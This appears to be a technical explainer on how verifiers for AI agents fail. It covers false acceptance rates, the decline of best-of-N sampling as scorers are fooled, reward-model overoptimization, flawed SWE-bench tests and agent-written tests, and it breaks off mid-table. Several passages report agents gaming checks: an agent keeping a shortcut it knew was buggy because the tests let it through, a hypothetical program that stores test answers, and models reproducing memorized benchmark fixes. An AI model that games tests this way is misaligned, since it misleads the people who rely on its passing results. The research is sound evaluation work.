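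With a different verifier, a weak model can come close to a stronger one. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge 64 answers per problem from each of 15 models. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points without a verifier. When the system picked at random from the answers that GPT-4o accepted, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. This is consistent with the results of Stroebl and colleagues, because their strong model had only one attempt and no verifier, while both Gemma models had the same verifier and the same number of attempts. The smaller gap shows that a weak model's disadvantage depends on how well the verifier catches that model's errors.

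### How many attempts to make when errors are costly

So far, a wrong result has counted the same as no result. In practice it is often worse, since a bug that reaches users can cost more than an unsolved task. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave a correct program a value of 1, a false acceptance a cost of c, and no submission a value of 0. A result that is correct with probability q is then worth q − c(1 − q), which is positive only if

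q > c/(1 + c)

If an error does as much harm as a success does good, accepted results have to be correct more than half the time to be useful on balance. If an error does four times as much harm, they have to be correct more than 80% of the time.

When a task's difficulty is known, an answer that passes the check is equally likely to be correct on every attempt, so a system should either keep trying until an answer passes or not try at all. A limit of, say, three attempts makes sense only when the difficulty is unknown. Each rejection then makes it more likely that the task is hard, and on hard tasks an answer that passes is less likely to be correct.

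Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model of this to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. It has 58% easy tasks, which the model solves 87% of the time, and 42% hard ones, which it solves 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of the wrong ones. These values give the following results for each attempt:

| Attempt | Tasks on which this attempt is the first to pass | Share of those results that are correct |
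|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 84% |
| 2 | 15% | 58% |
| 3 | 7% | 42% |
| 4 | 4% | 38% |

With a penalty of 1 for an error, the system should make a second attempt but not a third. With a penalty of 4, it should stop after one attempt, and with a penalty of 10, it should not submit anything. With no penalty, it should keep trying indefinitely, but success rises only from 56% to 72%, even though coverage approaches 100%.

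The measurements on real programs gave similar results. Stroebl and colleagues drew 200 programs per HumanEval task from four models of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, reshuffled their order 1,000 times, and averaged the reward for every number of attempts. With a penalty of 4 for accepting a wrong program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even though the calculation put no penalty on the attempts themselves. At lower penalties the models differed more. False acceptances rose steeply with further attempts for Llama 3.1 70B. They rose only gradually for Code Llama and for Cohere's Command models, so many more attempts were worthwhile for those models. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

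Accepting a wrong program may cause problems beyond the tests it fails. For every model tested, the wrong programs that passed the check were also less readable than the correct ones, because they followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less often.

### Stronger models' mistakes pass more often

The results a verifier accepts from a stronger model are more often correct, but the model's wrong results are also more likely to pass. A verifier is therefore not necessarily safer with a stronger model.

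Iyengar measured how often tests accept wrong programs, using programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released. On HumanEval+, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across all 17 models, those with higher single-attempt accuracy tended to have a larger share of their wrong programs accepted, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.95 across ten models on MBPP+. For three models tested on a set of competition problems, the two rankings matched.

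Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, and both papers use the term "false positive rate". But the main result of Stroebl and colleagues concerns the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as models get better. Iyengar's figures give the share of wrong programs that are accepted, which rises. By Bayes' rule the two are related as follows:

share of accepted attempts that are wrong = f(1 − p) / (tp + f(1 − p))

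A stronger model has a higher f but a lower 1 − p, so the result depends on which changes more. The table combines Iyengar's two false-acceptance rates with made-up solve rates of 10% and 85%, and assumes the tests accept every correct program.

| Out of 2,000 attempts | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | 1,700 |
| Wrong | 1,800 | 300 |
| Wrong but accepted | 27 (1.5% of wrong attempts) | 93 (31% of wrong attempts) |
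| Share of accepted attempts that are wrong | 12% | 5% |

The false acceptance rate, f, is about 20 times as high for the strong model, but the weak model makes six times as many wrong attempts and has far fewer correct ones to dilute the errors. Using the weak model's f of 1.5% for the strong model, instead of 31%, would make it seem that only 0.3% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, rather than 5%. A team that upgrades its agent therefore has to measure f again.

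Models that act as judges have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct answer, its approval would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by about 3 for Llama and by only 1.2 for Qwen3. This may be because weak models contradict themselves or make slips that a reader can spot, while a strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the solution looks sound.

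For verifiers that give a score, part of the problem may be where the pass mark is set. Iyengar compared wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B using 19 reward models. With the same pass mark for both, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. When Iyengar set a separate pass mark for each model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only nine, which is what chance would produce. These reward models had given the larger model higher scores for both correct and wrong answers. This adjustment isn't possible with a test suite that only passes or fails a program.

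### False rejections and the limits of the formula

When the verifier rejects a correct attempt, the agent has to run again, and a later wrong attempt may pass first. If the verifier in the first example accepted only 45% of correct attempts instead of 90%, and still accepted 10% of wrong ones, the ceiling on the easier task would fall from 69% to 53%. False rejections don't change the ceiling only if the verifier never accepts a wrong attempt.

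Rejecting correct answers does the most damage when there is no second attempt. Iyengar analysed runs of a 32-billion-parameter software agent on SWE-bench Verified, with a language model estimating the probability that each fix was correct. With one run per issue, the agent solved 32.5% of the issues. Discarding every fix with an estimate below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the filter threw away nearly a quarter of the correct fixes. A system that has to submit something anyway could avoid this loss by submitting the rejected fix.

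A stricter verifier usually rejects more correct answers but accepts fewer wrong ones, which can be worthwhile. Suppose a higher pass mark halves t to 0.45 but cuts f from 0.1 to 0.02. On the easier task, the ceiling then rises from 69% to 85%, while the average number of attempts needed before one is accepted rises from about four to more than nine. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived the same ceiling a year before Iyengar and studied this trade-off in general. They proved that knowing the accuracy at lenient pass marks is almost no help in predicting the accuracy at strict ones, because the two depend on different parts of the verifier's score range.

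In one set of experiments, Qwen3-1.7B answered school mathematics questions, and either Qwen3-4B or the much larger Qwen3-32B scored the answers. The two judges gave the same accuracy with few attempts per question, and a difference appeared only with more attempts. A trial with few attempts would therefore have made the smaller judge look just as good as the larger one.

The formula uses the same t and f for every task, but they can differ between easy and hard tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that judges reject correct answers more often on hard problems, which further lowers an already low ceiling. A judge often works out its own answer first, and that answer is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem. The judge's own answer was wrong in 39% of the false rejections on the study's hard problems. In the software-agent data, the model that assessed the fixes was more lenient on easy issues.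 An error rate averaged over all issues therefore misstates the verifier's error rate on hard ones, and using separate rates for each issue roughly halved Iyengar's forecasting error.

The formula also assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, and Iyengar warns that near-duplicate answers could bias it, especially when N is large. Stroebl and colleagues had to treat the extended tests as the truth, but those tests may also miss bugs, in which case the real ceilings are even lower. They also left out 14 HumanEval+ tasks and 29 MBPP+ tasks on which some programs failed the original tests but passed the extended ones, so their verifier never rejects a correct program. The results changed little when they put those tasks back, but tests written by a language model could well reject correct programs more often than these human-written ones.

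The ceiling a/s applies to a system that treats all accepted attempts alike. A system that submits its highest-scoring attempt can do better or worse, because its limit depends on how often attempts with the very highest scores are correct.

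## Why picking the highest score can get worse with more samples

Many verifiers score each attempt, and the simplest way to use the scores is to submit the highest-scoring attempt, a method called *best-of-N*. More attempts can lower best-of-N's success rate on a task, because the top score tends to rise with each added attempt and the very highest scores may belong mostly to wrong attempts. When a system instead picks at random among accepted attempts, more attempts never lower its success rate.

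### What happens at the top of the scale

Iyengar gives an exact formula for this. Sort the scores into bands, from lowest to highest. For each band b, let r[b] be the chance that an attempt lands in it, and r_c[b] the chance that an attempt lands in it and is correct. Let R_b be the chance that an attempt lands in band b or a lower one. Then

success with N attempts = Σ_b (R_b^N − R_{b−1}^N) × r_c[b] / r[b]

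The part in brackets is the chance that b is the highest band any of the N attempts reaches. The fraction is the share of attempts in that band that are correct. As N grows, it becomes almost certain that some attempt lands in the top band, so the success rate approaches the share of top-band attempts that are correct.

Suppose an agent solves a task 30% of the time and a verifier sorts its attempts into three bands:

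| Band | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts | All attempts | Share of the band that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1% | 2% | 1.7% | 18% |
| Good | 79% | 18% | 36.3% | 65% |
| Poor | 20% | 80% | 62.0% | 10% |

The formula then gives these results:

| Attempts | Coverage | Chance that the winner is from the top band | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 5% | 50% |
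| 10 | 97% | 16% | 57% |
| 30 | over 99% | 40% | 46% |
| 100 | over 99% | 82% | 26% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 18% |

Success peaks at 58% with eight attempts. Until then, adding attempts mainly replaces poor winners with good ones, but beyond eight it mainly replaces good winners with top-band ones, most of which are wrong. From 79 attempts on, the system does worse than picking at random. The verification gap grows from 40 percentage points at 10 attempts to 74 at 100.

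The same scores would work well with a pass mark. If the system picked at random from all attempts in the good and top bands, success would rise to 63% and stay there as the number of samples grew. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem with picking the highest score, because a random correct attempt scores higher than a random wrong one 79% of the time, counting ties as half.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study the version for continuous scores. Let u be the rank of an attempt's score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the share of attempts at that rank that are correct. Then

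success with N attempts = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du

The factor N u^(N−1) is the probability density of the winner's rank. With 10 attempts, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about a tenth of the time, and with 64 attempts, nearly half the time. Gui and colleagues prove that if Q never falls as rank rises, success never falls as N rises. Success can therefore decline only if, somewhere on the scale, higher-scoring attempts are less likely to be correct. If this happens only in the top 1%, it is barely noticeable until N approaches 100.

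### Why the best-looking attempts can be wrong

A score combines an attempt's real quality with the verifier's error, so picking the highest score also favors attempts that the verifier overrates. The damage depends on how common very large errors are. Gui and colleagues analyze what happens as N grows, assuming that the error is independent of quality. If the errors follow a normal distribution, where extreme values are very rare, the quality of the selected attempt keeps improving. With a Laplace distribution, where extreme values are more common, it levels off. With still heavier tails, it eventually falls back to that of a random pick, because an extreme score is then almost always due to an extreme error rather than high quality.

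If a verifier's errors are independent of quality, picking the highest score cannot do worse than a random pick in the long run. In the example, however, the verifier makes its worst mistakes mostly on wrong attempts. Gui and colleagues show that even normally distributed errors can make best-of-N worse than chance when they vary most for poor attempts. One of their simulated verifiers failed this way even though it ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time.

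Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach a similar conclusion by treating selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct attempt and the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one attempt to two helps if a correct attempt beats a wrong one in more than half of all pairs. With many attempts, only the upper tails of the two score distributions matter. If both are normal, and correct attempts score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, success first rises and then falls towards zero. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

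N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation of correct (c) and wrong (w) attempts. This is very sensitive to the difference in spread. Suppose correct attempts score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation of wrong attempts is 1.4, N* is about 23. If it is 1.2, N* is about 270,000. A small error in measuring the spread can therefore make an estimate of the safe number of attempts useless.

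Yano and colleagues used six recent reward models to score the samples that Brown and colleagues had released, 10,000 for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model. Correct answers had the higher average score, but wrong answers often varied more, and this combination leads to a decline. They also propose a way to stop early without an answer key. After at least 32 samples, the system fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, treats the higher one as the correct answers, and stops once it has passed the estimated N*. With one reward model that was especially prone to the problem, this improved accuracy on the datasets where best-of-N declined, but not on those where accuracy kept rising. The method also assumes that the higher-scoring group is the correct one, which may be false when the verifier is bad.

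### From a puzzling drop to a scaling law

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) reported the decline in one of the first experiments with trained verifiers. The paper introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems. The researchers had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. On the test problems, the system submitted the solution that the verifier scored highest. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. The researchers suggested that a longer search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". They used 100 solutions by default, which gave most of the benefit with much less computation, and proposed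 letting several of the top-ranked solutions vote on the answer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it compare pairs of responses to written instructions, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons. Best-of-N selected the response that a small model scored highest, and the gold model's score for that response served as the true score.

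To measure how strongly selection changes a model's output, Gao and colleagues used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the model gives a response y with probability π₀(y), and the system submits it with probability π(y), the divergence is

KL = Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

This is the average, over submitted responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made them. It is zero if selection changes nothing. For best-of-N it follows from the winner's rank. A random response is equally likely to have any rank, while the winner's rank has density N u^(N−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density over winners gives

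KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The result is 1.4 for 10 responses, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. It is exact if no two responses tie. In general it is an upper bound, which *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) credits to Beirami and colleagues.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score fitted the curve

true score = d(α − βd)

where 0 is the average score of a single response and α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. The first term grows at about the same rate as the true score would with a perfect scorer. If quality is normally distributed, the best of N responses is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average when N is large, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes, and d also grows roughly as √(log N). It already includes some loss from the reward model's errors, however. When the reward model's own scores are plotted against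 d, they rise more steeply than α, and Gao and colleagues interpret the difference as the effect of random error in the scoring. The second term is a further loss, which grows faster and eventually outweighs the gain.

The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, the decline takes many more responses than the rise. If the peak came at 100 responses, the true score would not return to its starting level until about five million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 responses per instruction and then confirmed its prediction for 60,000.

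Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the true score and reduced its decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Selection helped a larger response-writing model less, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence. The gold model was itself learned, so these results show how one model's scores differ from another's, and reward model scores might differ from human judgements in other ways.

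*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. It found that performance grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of training comparisons. Under this law, extra samples stop helping beyond a limit set by the amount of training data, but they do not necessarily hurt.

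### When best-of-N is close to optimal, and a correction

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how much of the decline is unavoidable with an imperfect scorer. They compare the selected response with what a better model would produce and bound the shortfall. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

shortfall ≤ C/N + √(N × ε²)

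Here ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on ordinary responses from the base model. C measures how much more often the better model gives good responses than the base model does. For a task with right and wrong answers, it is 1/p if the better model gives only the base model's correct answers. (Huang and colleagues call C "coverage", but it is not pass@k.)

More samples shrink the first term, because a good response is more likely to be among them. But the second term grows, because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely as it would be with a single sample. A scorer that is perfect on 99 responses in 100 but completely wrong on the other has a mean squared error of only 0.01. With 100 samples, the second term reaches 1, the full range of the reward, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. The bound describes the worst case, and a scorer whose errors are spread evenly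 may do much better.

With the best choice of N, the quality of the result depends on the largest ratio between the better model's probability of giving a response and the base model's. If that ratio is small, best-of-N comes close to the best result any method can guarantee. This holds for right-or-wrong tasks, where the largest ratio is also 1/p. For a task that the model solves 20% of the time (p = 0.2), with a typical scoring error ε of 0.1, the best N should in theory be roughly a dozen, up to a constant factor. If the better model is much more likely to give a few responses that the base model rarely gives, best-of-N can fall short whatever N is. In practice, p and ε are unknown for a new task, so the right N is also unknown.

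The correction that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how strongly a high score can favour a response, however many samples there are. It works as follows:

1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Give each response the weight (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. The constant β sets the degree of caution, and the method chooses λ so that the average weight is 1.
3. Go through the responses in order and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Submit the first one accepted.

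In the three-band example, let the scores be 1 for top, 0.8 for good and 0 for poor, and let β be 0.1. With many samples, λ is then about 0.55, so a top attempt has a weight of 4.5, a good one 2.5 and a poor one 0. The system submits a top attempt 8% of the time and succeeds 62% of the time, and more samples don't change these rates. Best-of-100, by comparison, submits a top attempt 82% of the time. But if β is below about 0.003, only top attempts have any weight, and success falls to 18%, the same as with unlimited best-of-N.

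The guarantee is that, for a fixed β and enough samples, the shortfall stays below a certain level. Accuracy can still decline somewhat if it starts above that level. In tests with the small model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 samples per problem, the correction helped most when the scorer was weak:

| GSM8K scorer | Change in accuracy with best-of-N | Change with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
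| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

These changes are relative to a single response. The comparison favours the correction, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for it but did not tune the number of samples for best-of-N. A team using the OASST scorer could also have avoided the loss by drawing fewer samples. With the two largest scorers, best-of-N did just as well even at 8,192 samples, which is expected if their highest scores are reliable.

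### Where the decline appears in practice

The decline seems uncommon with a few dozen samples. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, responses with scores in the top eighth were at least as likely to be correct as a random response. All six exceptions involved short programming problems from MBPP+. On those problems, accuracy with the reward model Eurus-RM-7B peaked at two samples and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three others, accuracy fell with every increase from a single sample. One of these was Nemotron-340B, by far the largest of them, which lost 7.6 points. Even a large reward model can therefore give unreliable top scores on a particular task.

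A simple test of a reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted these failures about as well as a direct check of the top scores. The direct check also shows the N at which the failures begin, but it needs enough labelled attempts to cover that N, so a pool of 32 cannot show that picking from 100 would be safe.

The way a reward model receives its input can also affect whether accuracy falls with more samples. When the Tulu-3 8B reward model received both the question and the answer, accuracy showed no clear decline on 500 mathematics problems with up to 256 answers each. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at four samples and had dropped by 6 points at 256. Hiding the question but keeping the usual conversation layout did not cause a clear decline, so the changed format may have contributed to the drop.

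An agentic verifier's highest scores may also be more reliable. *AgentV-RL* (2026) compared best-of-N on MATH500 using different verifiers. With Qwen2.5-7B reading the answers, accuracy fell from 53.0% with 32 samples to 51.0% with 128. With an agentic verifier built on Qwen3-4B, it rose from 73.8% to 79.0%. The underlying models differ, so the agentic method may not explain all of the improvement. With a similar verifier built on Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose only one point over the same range.

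Those attempts were answers to mathematics problems. The evidence for full agent runs covers only much smaller numbers of attempts. In the SWE-bench Verified data that Iyengar analysed, submitting the fix with the highest estimated probability of being correct beat all three fixed pass marks with two or more runs. With 16 runs, it was 4.4 points better than the best of them. Part of the advantage comes from always submitting something, because a system with a pass mark fails whenever it rejects every run.

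Iyengar found no public data with more than about 25 labelled runs of one agent per SWE-bench issue. Even with 25 runs, the selected run comes from the top 1% of scores only about a fifth of the time, so a serious fault in that range could go largely unnoticed. The judges that Suvarna and colleagues tested still beat a random pick with 32 command-line runs per task, but this does not show whether they would have done better with fewer runs. Extending the SWE-bench test to 64 runs per issue would take about 32,000 runs.

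*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also points out that best-of-N can select a misleading attempt only if the agent produces one. If one run in a thousand fools the verifier, 100 runs have a 10% chance of including such a run, and 1,000 runs have a 63% chance. Training against the verifier can remove this limit by making such runs more common.

### Scores that reflect the task instead of the attempt

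A verifier can seem to separate correct runs from wrong ones when it mostly separates easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose an agent solves one task 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and a verifier gives every run of the easy task a score of 0.8 and every run of the hard one 0.2. If all the runs are mixed together, a correct run outscores a wrong one 80% of the time, counting ties as half. But within each task, every run has the same score, so the verifier can't help choose between them.

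The usual measure of separation is the *AUC*, the chance that a random correct attempt scores higher than a random wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found an AUC of 0.79 when pooling runs from all issues, but 0.75 when comparing only runs of the same issue. Issues the agent solved more often had higher average scores, with a correlation of 0.59. For best-of-N, the relevant figure is 0.75, because it only compares runs of the same issue.

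This seemingly small difference affects forecasts. Iyengar used six runs per issue to predict how best-of-N would do with 16. With pooled scores, the formula overestimated the success rate by 5.3 points. Allowing each issue its own average score cut the error to 2.4 points. The shape of the top of the scale mattered even more. When Iyengar replaced the observed spread of scores around each issue's average with a normal distribution, the forecast was 7.4 points too low. A simple curve fitted to the results of the first few runs matched the accuracy of the best version of the formula at 16 runs and was more accurate on average over smaller numbers of runs.

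## Deterministic verifiers such as tests, state checks and proof checkers

A deterministic verifier applies a fixed rule, such as running a test suite or comparing a database with its expected state. It should give the same verdict on the same result, no matter how confident the agent's report is. Its errors come mainly from the rule, which may cover too little of the task or include requirements that weren't stated in the task.

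### Unit and regression tests

A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and checks the result against the one the test's author expected. SWE-bench uses two groups of tests for each GitHub issue, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Tests in the first group fail on the original code and should pass once the agent has fixed the issue. The second group contains regression tests, which pass on the original code and should still pass afterwards if the fix has not broken other features. A fix counts only if it passes every test in both groups.

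A pass guarantees that the program gave the expected results on the tested inputs, in the environment where the tests ran. The evidence it gives about other inputs depends on the choice of tests. If a bug affects a share q of the inputs and a suite tries n inputs at random, the suite misses the bug with probability (1 − q)^n. If the bug affects 1% of inputs, 20 random tests miss it 82% of the time, and it takes 299 tests to bring that below 5%. Programmers can do better by choosing inputs that are likely to cause failures, such as empty lists or very large numbers, but any number of these tests can still miss a bug that nobody thought of.

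A check can also judge every returned answer correctly and still fail to detect that another is missing. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) calls this the completeness blind spot. One SWE-bench issue concerns a function in the algebra library SymPy that should return all the roots of an equation in modular arithmetic but omits 0 when 0 is a root. Substituting each returned root into the equation would confirm that it is correct but would not reveal that 0 is missing.

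### Audits of SWE-bench's tests

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the benchmark. Tasks outside the audit may have flaws too.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure, read type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. The SymPy issue is one of these, because its tests come from a change that also fixed two other issues.

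Tests like these favor an agent that has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify, and the model's reasoning identified the Django version that had introduced the parameter. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. OpenAI therefore stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

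OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found that 200 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken, while a separate review by engineers found 249. Some tests were too weak to catch incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. The best score on the benchmark had reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, that score must include passes on at least roughly a third of the broken ones.

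Project maintainers, who decide which changes enter the code, judge fixes on more than whether they pass tests. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 fixes that AI agents from 2024 and 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified issues. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. Even after adjustment for this inconsistency, they would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The adjusted merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate.

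Not all of these rejections reveal false acceptances. Some fixes failed to solve the issue or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to respond to comments.

The maintainers rarely found the opposite error. They reviewed fixes that the tests had rejected for 27 issues, and they would have merged a rejected fix for only one of them. OpenAI found many more unfair tests because it audited tasks that its model often failed, and unfair tests are one cause of such failures.

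### Checks of the final state

Agents often change something other than code, such as a booking or a configuration file. A state check inspects what the agent left behind. If it compares the whole database with the one correct end state, as τ-bench's grader does, a pass guarantees that the database has all the required changes and no others.

A deployed system doesn't have the correct end state to compare against, because someone would have to carry out the task to produce it. It can check only conditions that someone has written in advance. If a customer asks to move a flight to Tuesday and the check only looks for a Tuesday booking, an agent that makes the new booking but doesn't cancel the old one will pass. The check needs a second condition, that the old booking is gone, and perhaps a third about the amount charged.

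A state check also covers only the part of the world it inspects. A check of the booking database won't catch an email sent to the wrong customer. If the agent deletes a record and later restores it, the final state looks correct even though the record was missing for a while.

Comparing two states can make a check more specific. CyberGym, a security benchmark, asks an agent to write an input that triggers a known flaw in a program. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the input counts only if it crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one. This excludes inputs that crash both versions for an unrelated reason. But the check needs a patched version, so it works only for flaws that someone has already found and fixed. An agent searching for unknown flaws can confirm that its input causes a crash, but it can't make this comparison.

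### Full marks for a faulty eigenvalue program

A task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, the benchmark of command-line work, shows how much a set of tests can miss. The task, largest-eigenval, asks for a program that finds the eigenvalue of largest magnitude and its eigenvector for matrices up to 10 × 10. An eigenvector of a matrix A is a vector v for which Av = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. The program must be faster than a reference routine from the library NumPy, and its results must satisfy `np.allclose`, a NumPy function that checks whether two arrays, here Av and λv, agree entry by entry within a small tolerance.

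The agent wrote fast native code for the general case and a shortcut for 2 × 2 matrices. For a matrix with top row a, b, the shortcut solves a quadratic equation for the eigenvalue λ and returns the eigenvector [b, λ − a] whenever b is not zero. The algebra is correct, but the formula can fail when λ and a are so close that rounding makes them equal.

Sun and colleagues built a verifier that runs its own checks, and it found such a case after testing 4,083 arrays. The matrix entries are roughly a = b = −5.4 × 10²³, c = −0.53 and d = 0.93. The exact λ differs from a by about half a unit, but the numbers a computer can store near this size are about 67 million apart. The program therefore computes λ − a as zero and returns the eigenvector [−1, 0]. The second entry is then 0.53 in Av but 0 in λv, so `np.allclose` fails. NumPy's own routine passes on the same matrix.

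Terminal-Bench nevertheless gave the program the full reward of 1.0. The benchmark has two correctness tests, and both reset the random seed to zero before drawing their matrices, so they check the same nine matrices, one for each size from 2 to 10. The speed test draws another 100 matrices per size but measures only time and discards the results. A fast program that stored the answers for the nine matrices and returned nonsense for all others would also have earned the full reward.

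Using new seeds and checking the results of the speed test would stop such a program, but probably would not have caught this bug. All the test matrices come from a standard normal distribution, so their entries are rarely larger than 3 or 4. The agent tried 500 such matrices of each size and found no failures. To catch the bug, the tests would have needed matrices whose entries differ enormously in magnitude.

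Sun and colleagues call the result reward hacking, but much of the evidence fits an ordinary numerical bug. Using a formula that is correct on paper but unstable in rounded arithmetic is a common mistake. The program solves the general problem and shows no sign of treating the nine test matrices specially. Measured against the size of the matrix, as is usual for numerical accuracy, the mismatch of 0.53 is about one part in 10²⁴, far smaller than the rounding error this arithmetic normally allows. The mismatch matters here because the task's stated condition is `np.allclose`, which compares each entry separately.

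The agent later ran a stress test on matrices with entries of very different sizes, which reported a failure of `np.allclose` on a 2 × 2 matrix, but it kept the shortcut. This makes the fault more than an oversight, but "a known bug that weak tests let through" still describes it better than "reward hacking", because the program does what the task intends on ordinary matrices. Sun and colleagues' term would be right if the agent kept the shortcut because it expected the grader never to try such matrices. Either way, the passing result is a false acceptance for a system choosing between runs.

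### Tests that agents write themselves

SWE-bench's hidden tests come from fixes that people had already written, so a new issue has no such tests. An agent can run the project's current tests, which mostly check existing features, but it has to write its own tests for the new behavior.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified to see how these tests relate to success. In 3,000 of the runs, six models each attempted all 500 issues and chose whether to write tests. The last two columns of the table give averages for solved issues on which the model wrote test files. An assertion checks a condition automatically, while the print statements counted here only display a value for the agent to read.

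| Model | Issues with new test files | Issues solved | Assertions per issue | Print statements per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | 5.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | too few files | too few files |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | 2.9 | 19.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | 7.4 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | 3.6 | 15.9 |

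GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and came within three points of the best model. The three models that wrote test files most often solved the fewest issues. Models differ in many other ways, so this does not show that writing tests is harmful, but the presence of tests is clearly a poor indicator of success. Most of the files also serve more to display the program's values than to check them. They contain about three to seven times as many print statements as assertions, and a print statement cannot fail when the value is wrong.

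Test results did little to distinguish solved issues from unsolved ones either. Among issues with test files, about 20% of test runs on solved issues ended with an error code, compared with 21% on unsolved ones. These figures include errors unrelated to the tests and early runs meant to reproduce the bug, which ought to fail, so they don't show whether the tests passed on the final fix. That would be a more useful signal.

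In the other 2,000 runs, Chen and colleagues changed the instructions. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write new tests and told Kimi and DeepSeek not to:

| Model | New instruction | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
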